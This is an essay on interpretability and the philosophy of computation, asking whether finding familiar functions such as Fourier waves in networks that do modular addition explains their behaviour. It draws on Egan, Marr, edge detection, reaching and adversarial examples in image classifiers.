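# Recognizable mathematical functions inside trained neural networks, and whether finding them explains what the networks do

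## Trained networks, the functions they compute, and arithmetic on a circle

A neural network is a mathematical formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in stages, and outputs other numbers. Programmers choose the shape of the formula, and a training process sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many steps until the outputs match a collection of examples. Often the trained network does its job, but nobody can say how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out by studying the weights and the numbers that pass between the stages.

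Researchers occasionally find mathematical functions taught in school inside trained neural networks. In the best-known case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113 and found that it adds using sines and cosines. Researchers now tend to treat the case as solved. For example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on the related problem of modular multiplication, describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. The philosopher Frances Egan, writing about theories of the mind and brain, holds that we can explain a capacity by showing that a system computes a mathematical function we already understand. This raises the question of whether the sines and cosines explain the network's ability to add. Answering it requires some background on networks, circles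 and the word "function".

### The parts of a network

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a neuron as multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and a further number called the bias, and passing the total through a simple non-linear rule. The most common rule is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5 turns inputs of 3 and 1 into 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −1.5, which ReLU replaces with 0. Stacking neurons in layers would be pointless without a non-linear rule, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons.

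Language models and the modulo-113 network use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in a later draft of the same textbook. Each input symbol enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 0s with a single 1 in that symbol's place. The vector for the number 5 therefore contains nothing to show that 5 is next to 6. An embedding matrix, a table of weights with one row per symbol, replaces each one-hot vector with a list of learned numbers. Attention then moves information between positions. At each position it forms a weighted sum of the lists at that position and earlier ones, and it computes the weights for each input from the lists themselves. A layer of hidden neurons processes the result. An unembedding matrix then turns it into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

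Training adjusts the weights. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the loss is higher when the right answer receives less probability. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. This process doesn't require the weights to make sense to a reader, and a network can have billions of them. Meta's Llama 3.1, which Jurafsky and Martin give as an example of a large model, has 405 billion.

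### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. For a modulus P, the numbers run from 0 to P − 1, and a + b mod P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. For example, 5 + 4 mod 7 is 2, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

The task is popular because it is small. With a modulus of 113, there are only 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) compare such networks to the fruit flies studied in neuroscience, because both are small enough for someone to trace all the wiring.

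A clock face also suggests a way to do the sum. If the numbers 0 to P − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/P, where 2π is a full turn. For P = 7, each step is about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Adding the angles gives about 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, adding angles handles the wrap-around without the extra step that ordinary arithmetic needs.

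A network has no protractor, but it can hold the two coordinates of a point on the circle, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the summed angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The last step is to turn a point on the circle back into a number. One way is to give each candidate answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/P), which is the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the true sum. The right answer scores 1, the maximum. With P = 7, its two neighbours score 0.62, the next two candidates score −0.22, and the farthest two score −0.90.

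That works well for 7 but badly for 113, where the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998 and a little noise could change the result. Using several circles with different step sizes fixes this. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency, so each step of 1 moves k places round. (If P is prime, every frequency from 1 to P − 1 still visits all P places before it repeats. On a 12-hour clock, steps of 2 would reach only half the hours.) Numbers that are neighbours on one circle lie far apart on another. For P = 7, adding up the scores from frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gives the right answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5. A network doesn't need every frequency to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. One that Pearce and colleagues trained on addition modulo 67 used only the frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

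### Finding waves in a list of numbers

The discrete Fourier transform reveals frequencies that people can't see by reading a table of weights. It takes a list of P numbers and calculates how much of each wave the list contains.

An example with P = 5 is the list 3, −0.618, 1.618, 1.618, −0.618. The transform compares the list with a constant and with the cosine and sine waves that complete one or two whole cycles in five steps. (Three cycles in five steps pass through the same points as two cycles run backwards, so higher frequencies are redundant.) The constant part is the average of the list, which is 1. To find the amount of the frequency-k cosine, the transform multiplies each entry by the cosine's value at the same place, adds the products, and multiplies the total by 2/5. The total is 0 for frequency 1 and 5 for frequency 2, so the amounts are 0 and 2. Both sine amounts are 0. The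 list is therefore a constant plus a single wave, 1 + 2 cos(2π·2a/5), for a from 0 to 4.

The transform turned five numbers into five new ones (1, 0, 0, 2, 0), from which the original list can be rebuilt exactly. It can show that a list is sparse, meaning that a few waves account for nearly all of it. Many lists are not sparse. The one-hot list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 contains frequencies 1 and 2 in equal amounts, and a list of random numbers usually contains some of every frequency.

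In a network that adds modulo P, the weights connecting a hidden neuron to the P possible inputs form such a list. Pearce and colleagues transformed the lists from their modulo-67 network, where 33 frequencies were possible, and sorted the neurons by their dominant frequency. The weights were noisy early in training. By the time the network could correctly add numbers in combinations it had not trained on, the weights had become periodic and their transform much sparser.

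### Functions, rules and procedures

The claim that a network "computes a cosine" is about a function, and mathematicians use that word in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) distinguishes functions as sets of pairs, each matching an input with its one output, from functions as rules for getting the output from the input. The expressions x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 yield the same pairs, so they give one function in the first sense and arguably two in the second. The first sense is standard today. Dirichlet proposed it in 1829, but according to Paul Taylor's textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful until about 1870.

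A procedure is more specific than either, because it is a series of steps that something can carry out. "The remainder after dividing a + b by P" is a rule that determines the right answer but doesn't specify how to find it. One could look it up in a table of all P × P sums, add a and b and subtract P if the total is at least P, or use rotations of a circle. All three procedures produce the same pairs of questions and answers, so a person who saw only those pairs couldn't tell which procedure was running.

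The vision scientist David Marr built this separation into a method for studying the brain. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) put the nature of a computation on one level of description and the algorithms that carry it out on the next, with mechanisms and hardware on two levels below. He later used a cash register as an example, which is summarized in the University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The top level is the theory of addition, which includes the fact that adding zero changes nothing. The next level is the procedure of adding the last digits first and carrying, and the bottom level is the wires and transistors.

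### Three things called "the function in the network"

A network small enough to write on one line shows where the confusion starts. Jurafsky and Martin give one, after an example by Goodfellow and colleagues, that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

Its task is to compute XOR, the logical operation whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is the same as addition modulo 2, which is like adding hours on a clock that has only the hours 0 and 1.

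| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The *weight formula* is the exact function the network computes, written out from all its weights and biases. For this network, it is y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)). It gives a value for any pair of numbers, including pairs the designers did not consider. For example, inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1. Inputs of 2 and 1 give 0, although 2 + 1 equals 1 modulo 2.

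The *task function* is the function the network is supposed to match, in this case addition modulo 2 on the four pairs in the table. The people who set the task choose this function. If the weights were wrong, the task function would be the same, but the network would fail to compute it.

An *internal function* is one that part of the network computes on the way to the output. The first hidden neuron computes the ordinary sum of the inputs. The second gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND and also the carry digit in binary addition. Together, they show a procedure for adding the inputs and then subtracting 2 if there is a carry. This is the second of the three ways of finding a remainder, with P = 2.

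The task function doesn't determine the internal functions. A network with hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), whose output adds them together, gives the same four answers, but it computes two differences instead of a sum and a carry. The internal functions don't determine the weights either. Doubling every weight and bias that feeds the original hidden neurons, and halving the weights that lead out of them, leaves the output the same for every input, but the first neuron now holds twice the sum. Most people would still say that it computes the sum, on a different scale. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about what counts as the same function, which can't be read off the numbers alone.

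Inspection is enough to find the internal functions of a network with nine weights and biases. The modulo-67 network has 24 hidden neurons and 3,216 weights, so finding its functions required a Fourier transform. Pearce and colleagues also built a much smaller network for the same task. They gave it the cosines and sines of the inputs and trained only the rest, and it reached perfect accuracy with five neurons and 20 weights. They then grouped the large network's neurons by frequency and found the five-neuron network's arrangement repeated in each group. Each group's contribution to the output followed the wave cos(2πk(a + b)/67), where k is the group's frequency.

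That wave is only an approximation. Pearce and colleagues prove that the five-neuron design gives an exact cosine if its neurons square their inputs, but with ReLU the curve deviates slightly from a cosine. The weight formula gives the network's exact output on every input, including its mistakes, and anyone who has the weights already has the formula. The familiar function takes a good deal of work to find, and it fits less well. What do researchers gain by finding it?

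## Egan's standard for a computational explanation

Egan, who works at Rutgers University, has developed an account of how identifying a mathematical function can help explain what the brain does. Neuroscientists often claim that part of the brain computes a textbook mathematical function, even when they know little about the neurons involved. Egan (2017) calls this strategy function-theoretic explanation in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*. The theorist picks out a mathematical function that people already understand independently of the theory, then shows that computing it in the system's normal surroundings amounts to exercising the capacity being explained. Egan's examples include a desert ant that computes the displacement to its nest and an integrator that tracks where the eyes are pointing. Edge detection and reaching show most clearly how the strategy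 works.

### Finding edges

An early stage of vision has to find the places where brightness changes sharply, because these are often the outlines of things. In Marr's 1982 theory, the visual system does this by computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian of the image on the retina. The calculation begins with a blur, which removes noise by replacing the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it. The weights are proportional to a Gaussian, or bell curve:

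G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

Here x and y are distances from the point, and σ sets the width of the blur. The Laplacian of the blurred image f is

∇²f = ∂²f/∂x² + ∂²f/∂y²

which measures how fast the slope of the brightness is changing at each point.

A single row of an image is enough to show the effect. Suppose the brightness jumps from 10 to 50 halfway along:

10, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50

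A small blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns this into 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. In one dimension, the Laplacian is the sum of a point's two neighbours minus twice the point. If the row continues unchanged at both ends, the result is 0, 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0, 0. The output changes sign exactly where the brightness jumps. Marr and Ellen Hildreth's model of edge detection finds edges by locating these changes of sign, which they call zero-crossings. A row that brightens steadily, such as 10, 20, 30, 40, produces only zeros away from its ends, so the model doesn't mark gentle shading as an edge.

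Egan (2014) points out in *How to think about mental content* that a device doing this calculation would compute the same function in an auditory system, or on a planet where light behaved differently. The calculation helps animals see because, in our world, a sharp change that appears at the same place under blurs of several widths usually marks a physical boundary, such as a change in depth, lighting or the orientation of a surface.

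### Reaching for a cup

Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's 2005 theory of motor control explains how a person picks up an object in view. Infinitely many paths lead from the hand to a cup on the table, but the hand usually takes a straight one at a smooth speed. Shadmehr and Wise break the task into three computations:

h = f(θ)

d = t − h

Δθ = g(d)

The brain first works out the position of the hand, h, from the joint angles θ and from sensations in the muscles. It subtracts h from the position of the target, t, to get the difference vector d, which is the distance and direction the hand has to travel. Both positions are in coordinates centred on the eyes. The brain then converts d into changes in the joint angles, Δθ.

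For example, if the hand is 10 cm to the right of the point the eyes are fixed on and 20 cm below it, and the cup is 25 cm to the right of that point and 5 cm above it, the difference is 15 cm to the right and 25 cm up. The brain keeps updating this difference as the hand and eyes move, aiming to bring it to zero.

Egan compares the brain's motor system to a mariner looking for buried treasure. The mariner is 10 miles east and 20 miles south of the home port and knows that the treasure is 25 miles east and 5 miles north of the port, so the mariner must sail 15 miles east and 25 miles north. Both the mariner and the motor system subtract vectors, though they have little else in common, and anyone who understands one calculation understands the other.

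### When a physical system computes a function

Brains and calculators contain physical states, such as firing rates and voltages, rather than numbers. Anyone who claims that one of them computes a function must therefore specify how its physical states map to numbers. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan splits this into two mappings, using the example of an adding device.

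The *realization mapping* groups physical states into types. In a calculator that works in binary, for instance, wires at 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts might both count as high, and any wire near 0 volts as low. The *interpretation mapping* assigns the types to numbers, so that high-low is 2, high-high is 3 and high-low-high is 5. The calculator computes addition if being in the states for any two numbers n and m causes it to go into the state for n + m. Write R for the realization mapping and I for the interpretation mapping, and suppose that the physical states p₁ and p₂ together cause p₃. The condition is then

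I(R(p₃)) = I(R(p₁)) + I(R(p₂))

for every pair of inputs. To get the condition for a different function, put that function in place of the plus sign.

For a system to compute a function, its input states have to cause its output states. A sheet of paper with the numerals 2, 3 and 5 written on it doesn't add, because the 2 and 3 didn't produce the 5.

The interpretation mapping also solves the problem of scale in the small XOR network, whose first hidden neuron could hold either the sum or twice the sum. If the mapping for the doubled version maps an activation of 2 to the number 1 and an activation of 4 to the number 2, both versions compute the sum. But the freedom to choose a mapping can be a problem, because it can change which function a device computes. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that swapping the interpretations of high and low turns an OR gate into an AND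 gate.

No physical system meets the condition perfectly. Addition is defined for infinitely many numbers, while a calculator can show only so many digits, and all physical systems are noisy. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that computational descriptions of the brain therefore can't be literally true. Egan replies in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that theorists can mean a description literally while accepting that it is only approximately true and may need revision. Egan adds that, by Kirchhoff's reasoning, laptops wouldn't literally compute either. I find no threshold in this reply for how good the approximation has to be, so anyone applying the standard to a real system has to supply one.

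### What a full theory contains

Explaining what a system achieves by computing a function takes more than identifying the function. In Egan's schema, a system S computes x, the capacity to be explained, by computing y, a mathematical function, in context z, its normal environment. The visual system finds the outlines of objects (x) by computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian (y) in a world where sharp changes in brightness at several scales usually mark boundaries (z). For reaching, much of the context is inside the body. Subtracting vectors moves the hand to the cup only because other parts of the brain supply the positions of the hand and the cup in the same coordinates and the muscles carry out the result.

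Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, calls the complete explanation the "theory proper" and lists five elements:

1. the mathematical function or functions that the device computes
2. the algorithms it uses to compute them
3. the structures that the algorithms maintain
4. the processes that operate on those structures
5. the ecological component, meaning the facts about the surroundings that explain why computing the function there amounts to succeeding at the task

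A theorist can use the functions, algorithms, structures and processes to predict what the device will do in any environment, including those where it would be useless. The ecological component explains why the device is useful in its normal environment. Egan holds that these five components together are enough to explain the capacity, although a complete theory would also describe how neurons realize the structures and processes.

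### Mathematical and cognitive content

Neuroscientists often say that a cell or a pattern of activity represents an edge, a face or a place. Egan's list deliberately leaves such statements out. Egan distinguishes two kinds of content, where content is what a state stands for.

*Mathematical content* is what a system's states represent as arguments and values of the function it computes. In the motor system, the inputs to the subtraction represent two vectors and the output their difference. This content follows from the claim that the system subtracts vectors. Egan treats it as essential because a device that computed a different function would be a different computational device.

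The philosopher Nico Orlandi doubts that this deserves the name "content". In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) reports that Egan's 2025 book compares computational descriptions to measurement. A scale assigns the number 7 to an object with a mass of seven grams, but the mass doesn't mean 7. Orlandi asks why brain states should mean numbers if the relationship is the same. Egan concedes much of this in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* and sees little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors. The important question for Egan is whether the mapping correctly describes how the states cause one another.

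*Cognitive content* is what the states stand for in the domain of the task, such as edges or the positions of objects. Egan calls it a gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory. One argument for this view uses an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of nearby objects. Visua has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, where light behaves differently. There the same states vary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps animals see. The two mechanisms compute the same functions with the same algorithms and hardware, but one seems to represent edges and the other shadows. Egan imagines a textbook publisher who wants one edition for both planets and has to say that the mechanism represents "edgedows". The book sells badly because readers on Earth want to know about edges. Egan concludes that the choice of content depends on the audience's interests,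 and that the mechanism is the same either way.

The state that makes a frog snap out its tongue correlates with the presence of flies, frog food and small dark moving things. A biologist explaining the frog's place in its habitat might say that the state represents flies, while one studying the frog's visual system might prefer to say that it represents small dark moving things. Egan doubts that any natural relation between the state and the world makes only one of these answers correct.

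Orlandi finds neither argument convincing. Difficulty in saying exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on what a scientist wants to explain. Orlandi also argues that Egan begs the question by assuming that two devices with the same mathematics are in the same kind of state. An aneroid barometer can be used as an altimeter or a tire gauge, and one might reasonably say that its states mean different things in the two uses.

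Egan thinks the gloss still has uses. It shows that a mathematical theory addresses the capacity people wanted to understand, and it helps them follow what is happening inside the system. It also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In poor light, a shadow can set off the structure that normally responds to edges. The filter has computed its function correctly, but the animal sees an edge that isn't there. If the filter overheats and produces the wrong value, the computation itself has failed.

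### A defence of cognitive content

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends cognitive content while accepting Egan's standard that content explains something only if it is both essential and naturalistic. Content is essential only if changing it would change what the system does with respect to some capacity, or how the system does it. Content is naturalistic only if it depends on facts about the system and the world, not on what is convenient for the scientist.

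Heemskerk argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both conditions. According to Heemskerk, the researchers distinguish neural states by what the states represent. Encoding and decoding relations determine this content, so what the system itself can discriminate and decode limits the content a scientist can assign. A scientist could not choose a different label just because it was more intuitive.

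Egan's likely answer, reconstructed from her other writings, is that facts about encoding and decoding concern which states go with which stimuli and what later processes do with those states, and that the theory proper already has room for both, under the ecological component and the processes. When a reader of the Brains Blog argued that nobody can choose the relevant correlations without first interpreting the states, Egan replied that a theorist can test hypotheses about what the states track without presupposing any interpretation. Egan could also object that Heemskerk's condition for being essential refers to a particular capacity, such as recognizing faces. If the same cells computed the same function for another capacity, their content would change but their mathematical description would not.

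The point about encoding and decoding seems the stronger of the two, but if the ecological component has to record in detail what each state tracks and how the rest of the system uses it, that component comes close to being a theory of content without the word "represents". Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, raise a different objection to Egan. They argue that neuroscientists can't identify the relevant structures without assigning content to them, which would make the realization mapping depend on the gloss. Still, Egan and Heemskerk agree that an explanation needs the function, the causal structure and the facts that connect them to the task, and a standard for computational explanation can be built on those.

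### Five tests

Egan claims several advantages for explanations of this kind. The functions are typically well understood before they are applied to a brain, and theorists often know several algorithms for computing them. Identifying a function can also show how seemingly unrelated inputs and outputs fit together. Egan imagines a scientist exclaiming, "I see what it's doing . . . it's an integrator!" Theorists usually specify the function by giving a way to compute it, so they can predict outputs for untried inputs. The function also allows them to describe some behavior as a mistake. If a drunk person's hand overshoots a cup, the explanation may be that the motor system miscalculated the difference vector. A list of physical events would describe the same movement without implying that anything had gone wrong.

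Egan doesn't present these advantages as a list of necessary conditions. Together with the definition of computing and the schema, however, they suggest five tests for a claim that a mathematical function explains what a system does:

1. Causal mapping: the system's states correspond to the function's arguments and values, and they cause one another in the way the function requires.
2. Prior understanding: people understood the function before they found it in the system, and this knowledge carries over.
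3. Prediction of new cases: the function gives the system's output for inputs that played no part in choosing it.
4. Right and wrong outputs: the function provides a standard by which some of the system's outputs could be mistakes.
5. Link to the capacity: facts about the system's surroundings explain why computing the function amounts to succeeding at the task.

A short rule that predicts new cases also unifies the old ones, so making sense of seemingly unrelated inputs and outputs is not a separate test.

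These tests exclude some accurate descriptions. A network's weight formula predicts every output, and its parts correspond exactly to the network's causal structure. But nobody has any prior understanding of a large network's formula, and a weight formula is a poor guide to mistakes, because when the small XOR network gets 2 + 1 wrong, its output still matches the formula exactly. Kepler's laws fail the tests for other reasons. They are well understood and predict where the planets will be, but Egan denies that the planets compute them. The solar system has no cognitive capacity for the laws to explain, and a planet that strayed from its predicted path would not have made a mistake.

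The tests for prediction and for mistakes can conflict. When a system's output differs from the function's value, either the system has made a mistake or the theorist has chosen the wrong function. A theorist who always blamed the system could defend any function. Egan's examples of mistakes avoid this problem because something has visibly disturbed normal operation. The person is drunk, or someone has dropped the calculator in water. Without independent evidence of such a disturbance, a mismatch should count against the proposed function.

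Prior understanding is the least strict of the five, since Egan says only that the functions are "typically" well understood in advance. Theorists start with a function they know and adjust it to fit what they observe, sometimes so much that no familiar description is left. Egan's example is Mitchell Marcus's 1980 model of how people process sentences. Marcus began with a standard parser, a program for working out grammatical structure, and added features to match human linguistic abilities. The resulting function could be described only in terms specific to the task. Egan still regards it as a computational model, even though much of what people knew about the original parser may no longer apply to it.

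## The difference between a known function and an understood one

Marcus's parser raises the question of how much people have to know about a function before it can explain anything. Egan writes that computational theories rely on "independently well-understood" functions, but doesn't define the phrase beyond calling these functions standard items in the applied mathematician's toolbox. A definition hardly seems necessary for functions as familiar as addition, integration and vector subtraction, but it is necessary for trained networks, because anyone with the weights can write out the exact function a network computes and still have no idea how it works.

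The phrase could mean that the function has a name and a place in applied mathematics, that mathematicians have proved theorems about it, that a person can predict its values without calculating them, or that people studied it before anyone used it to explain the system in question. Addition meets all four conditions, so only examples that meet some but not others can show which conditions matter.

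### Four harder functions

The Laplacian of a Gaussian, from Marr's theory of edge detection, does well on nearly every reading. One can combine the blur and the Laplacian into a single filter, which multiplies the brightness at distance r from a point by a weight proportional to

((r² − 2σ²)/σ⁴) exp(−r²/2σ²)

The weight is negative inside a circle of radius √2σ and positive outside it, and all the weights add up to zero. Anyone who knows this can predict much about the output without calculating it. A blank wall gives 0, however bright it is. Doubling the contrast of an image doubles the output. Doubling σ doubles the radius of the circle, so fine texture fades and only broader changes remain. The only doubtful reading is the last, which requires that people had studied exactly this function beforehand. It could exclude Egan's own main example, because although mathematicians knew both ingredients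 long before anyone had a computational theory of vision, the combination is best known from vision research, and some textbooks call it the Marr–Hildreth operator.

People understand an ideal version of the function here. Kirchhoff's *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* lists three idealizations in it: a continuous input without noise, a filter that extends over an infinite area, and infinite precision. Brains and computers can at best approximate this ideal, and some of what people know about it applies to the approximation better than the rest. For example, a filter on a grid of pixels can still give exactly 0 for a blank wall, but its sign changes show only which two pixels an edge lies between.

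A cryptographic hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, mixes its input through 64 rounds of simple operations, and its exact rule fits on a few pages. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the standard encodings of the two words differ by only one bit. Nobody can predict either fingerprint without running the procedure.

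A function can explain what a device does even if nobody can foresee the function's values. Suppose a sealed device can detect whether someone has altered a document, and an engineer discovers that it stores the document's SHA-256 fingerprint and later computes a new one for comparison. This explains the device's ability very well. The explanation relies on general facts about the function: the same input always gives the same output, and any change to the input almost certainly gives a different one. The unpredictability of the individual values even helps, because it makes the device hard to fool. The explanation also doesn't require a proof that SHA-256 is secure. Nobody has one, and cryptographers trust the function because of its design and because many attacks on it have failed.

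A polynomial with a million arbitrary coefficients has the form c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² and so on, up to the 999,999th power of x, with every c chosen at random. Mathematicians know many theorems about polynomials, including that the graph of this one has no jumps and crosses zero at most 999,999 times. But these theorems apply to every polynomial of that size, so we learn little from them about any particular one.

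Another theorem shows why such a polynomial would make a poor explanation. Exactly one polynomial with at most a million coefficients passes through any million points with different x-values, so a theorist with a million observations could always find one that fits. Suppose a system gives 1, 2 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The polynomial 1 + x/2 + x²/2 fits perfectly and predicts 7 at x = 3. If the system's output doubles each time x increases by 1, the true value is 8. Adding a fourth coefficient makes the polynomial fit this point too, but it then predicts 15 at x = 4, where the system gives 16.

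Having many coefficients doesn't by itself make a function hard to understand. The cosine can be written as a series with infinitely many of them (1, 0, −1/2, 0, 1/24, 0, −1/720 and so on), but one short rule gives them all.

A large network's weight formula is more like the arbitrary polynomial than the hash. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, observes that from a certain point of view deep networks are "nothing but parametrized functions", with parameters fitted to data by an algorithm. There are theorems about this class of functions too. For instance, the graph of a simple ReLU network's scores consists of flat pieces joined without gaps. But that is true for any weights, including the random ones the network had before training. Someone who explained the network by citing only its weight formula would have no equivalent of the general facts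 about SHA-256.

### Understanding as knowing what depends on what

Recent work on mathematical explanation helps show what the useful functions have in common. In *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, Fraser (2026) argues that a theorem helps explain a puzzling physical fact by connecting it to another fact that people understand independently, meaning that they already grasp some of the relevant things that second fact depends on.

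One of Fraser's examples is the bridges of Königsberg. In 1735, nobody in the town could find a walk that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. By a theorem of graph theory, such a walk exists only if the number of landmasses with an odd number of bridges is zero or two, and anyone can check by counting that Königsberg had four. People already know that this count depends on where the bridges are, and the theorem lets them apply that knowledge to the walks. For example, they can see that removing any one bridge would have made a walk possible, because only two landmasses would still have had an odd number.

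Fraser's idea is about facts, but applied to functions it suggests a better reading of Egan's phrase. For the purpose of explaining a capacity, a function is well understood to the extent that people can work out how its values depend on its arguments in the ways that matter to that capacity. They must be able to do this from what they know about the function independently of the system being explained. The Laplacian of a Gaussian meets this standard for edge detection. SHA-256 meets it for detecting altered documents, but if a device that sorted words by meaning turned out to rely on their SHA-256 fingerprints, its success would remain unexplained. The arbitrary polynomial and the large weight formula fail to meet the standard for almost any capacity.

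On this reading, it doesn't matter whether the function has a name or who studied it first. If mathematicians found a new function in a brain and then proved things about it, their proofs wouldn't depend on the brain and could help explain it.

This reading is awkward for Egan because it makes understanding depend on the audience. Fraser distinguishes two senses of "explain". In the first, a fact explains whatever depends on it, regardless of what anyone knows. In the second, an explanation shows a particular audience what something depends on. Fraser holds that pure mathematical facts explain only in the second sense. Egan treats cognitive content as a gloss partly because the choice of content depends on the audience's interests. If familiarity with a function also depends on the audience, then familiarity can't be what makes mathematical content part of the theory proper.

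Egan's view can accommodate this because it treats explanation as "typically interest-relative". For example, we can explain a forest fire by saying that someone started it deliberately, without describing the chemistry. Egan can therefore say that whether a system computes a function depends on its causal structure, while how much people learn from being told so depends on what they already know.

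### Facchin's argument from adversarial errors

An image classifier is a network that takes the pixels of a picture and assigns a probability to each label in a list, such as "tiger" or "bus". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered very slightly so that the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. Changing a single pixel is sometimes enough. People usually see no difference between the original picture and the altered one, although they can make similar mistakes under time pressure.

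Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, uses these errors against Egan. (Facchin also argues that a device's workings don't determine its mathematical contents, which is a separate objection.) The argument has six steps:

1. Mathematical content explains a system's behavior by predicting its outputs and accounting for the pattern of its successes and failures. When the motor system miscalculates the difference vector, for example, a larger error should make the hand miss the cup by more.
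2. People know the function that a classifier computes. It takes a list of pixel values to a probability for each label, and people built the classifier to compute it.
3. This knowledge did not lead anyone to predict adversarial errors, which came as a surprise.
4. The errors follow a pattern. A picture that fools one classifier is likely to fool others in the same way, including some with different numbers of layers or different training data.
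5. Classifiers with different weights have different mathematical contents, so the contents don't correlate with the shared errors.
6. The explanations that researchers have proposed refer to cognitive content, meaning what the classifiers represent in the pictures.

Facchin concludes that mathematical content and the ecological component are not always enough to explain what a system does.

Facchin gives two examples of such explanations. In the first, from 2019, Ilyas and colleagues define features mathematically as the properties that guide classification. A useful feature guides it correctly, and a robust one still does so after an adversarial change. On this account, classifiers make adversarial errors because they rely on features that are useful but not robust. Suppose photographs of cats often share a faint texture that people don't notice. A classifier could use it to recognize cats,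 and adding it to a photograph of a dog could then fool the classifier. Other classifiers might have learned to use the same texture, which would explain why the errors transfer. Facchin counts this as an appeal to cognitive content because the definition is meant to capture the ordinary idea of features as representations of things in the world, and because "robust" depends on which pictures people consider similar.

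The other explanation comes from Zhou and Firestone, also in 2019. They showed people adversarial pictures and asked which label a machine would choose. In every experiment, people picked the machine's label at rates well above chance. They suggest that classifiers fail to distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A plush toy, for example, may look like a tiger without looking to be one. This explanation clearly does involve cognitive content. It works best for pictures with visible oddities, such as patterns that seem meaningless to people but receive a confident label. It is harder to apply to changes that nobody can see, since people would have no basis for guessing the wrong label.

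### A type of function

I think the argument goes wrong at step 2, because "a probability for each label" describes a type of function rather than a particular one. A common kind of classifier takes in 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and gives out 1,000 probabilities. A network that gave every label a probability of 0.001 for every picture would fit this description, and so would one that always gave "tiger" a probability of 1. You can't predict from this description which pictures a classifier will get right, so it's no surprise that you can't predict its mistakes either. Saying that the motor system turns pairs of vectors into vectors, without mentioning subtraction, would be uninformative in the same way.

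The weight formula is a particular function, and it predicts the errors. People often make adversarial pictures by calculating from the weights which pixel changes will raise a wrong label's score fastest. But they know this formula only as someone with a list of a million coefficients knows the polynomial. Facchin's argument depends on a function that people understand but that fails to account for the errors, and neither the type nor the weight formula is such a function.

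Step 5 has a separate problem because Facchin counts a classifier's weights, and even its learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training), among its mathematical contents. Egan's term covers only the function's arguments and values. Two classifiers that give the same wrong label to the same picture have the same argument and roughly the same value, whatever their weights. This agreement only restates the shared error, and explaining the error would require a general property that both functions have.

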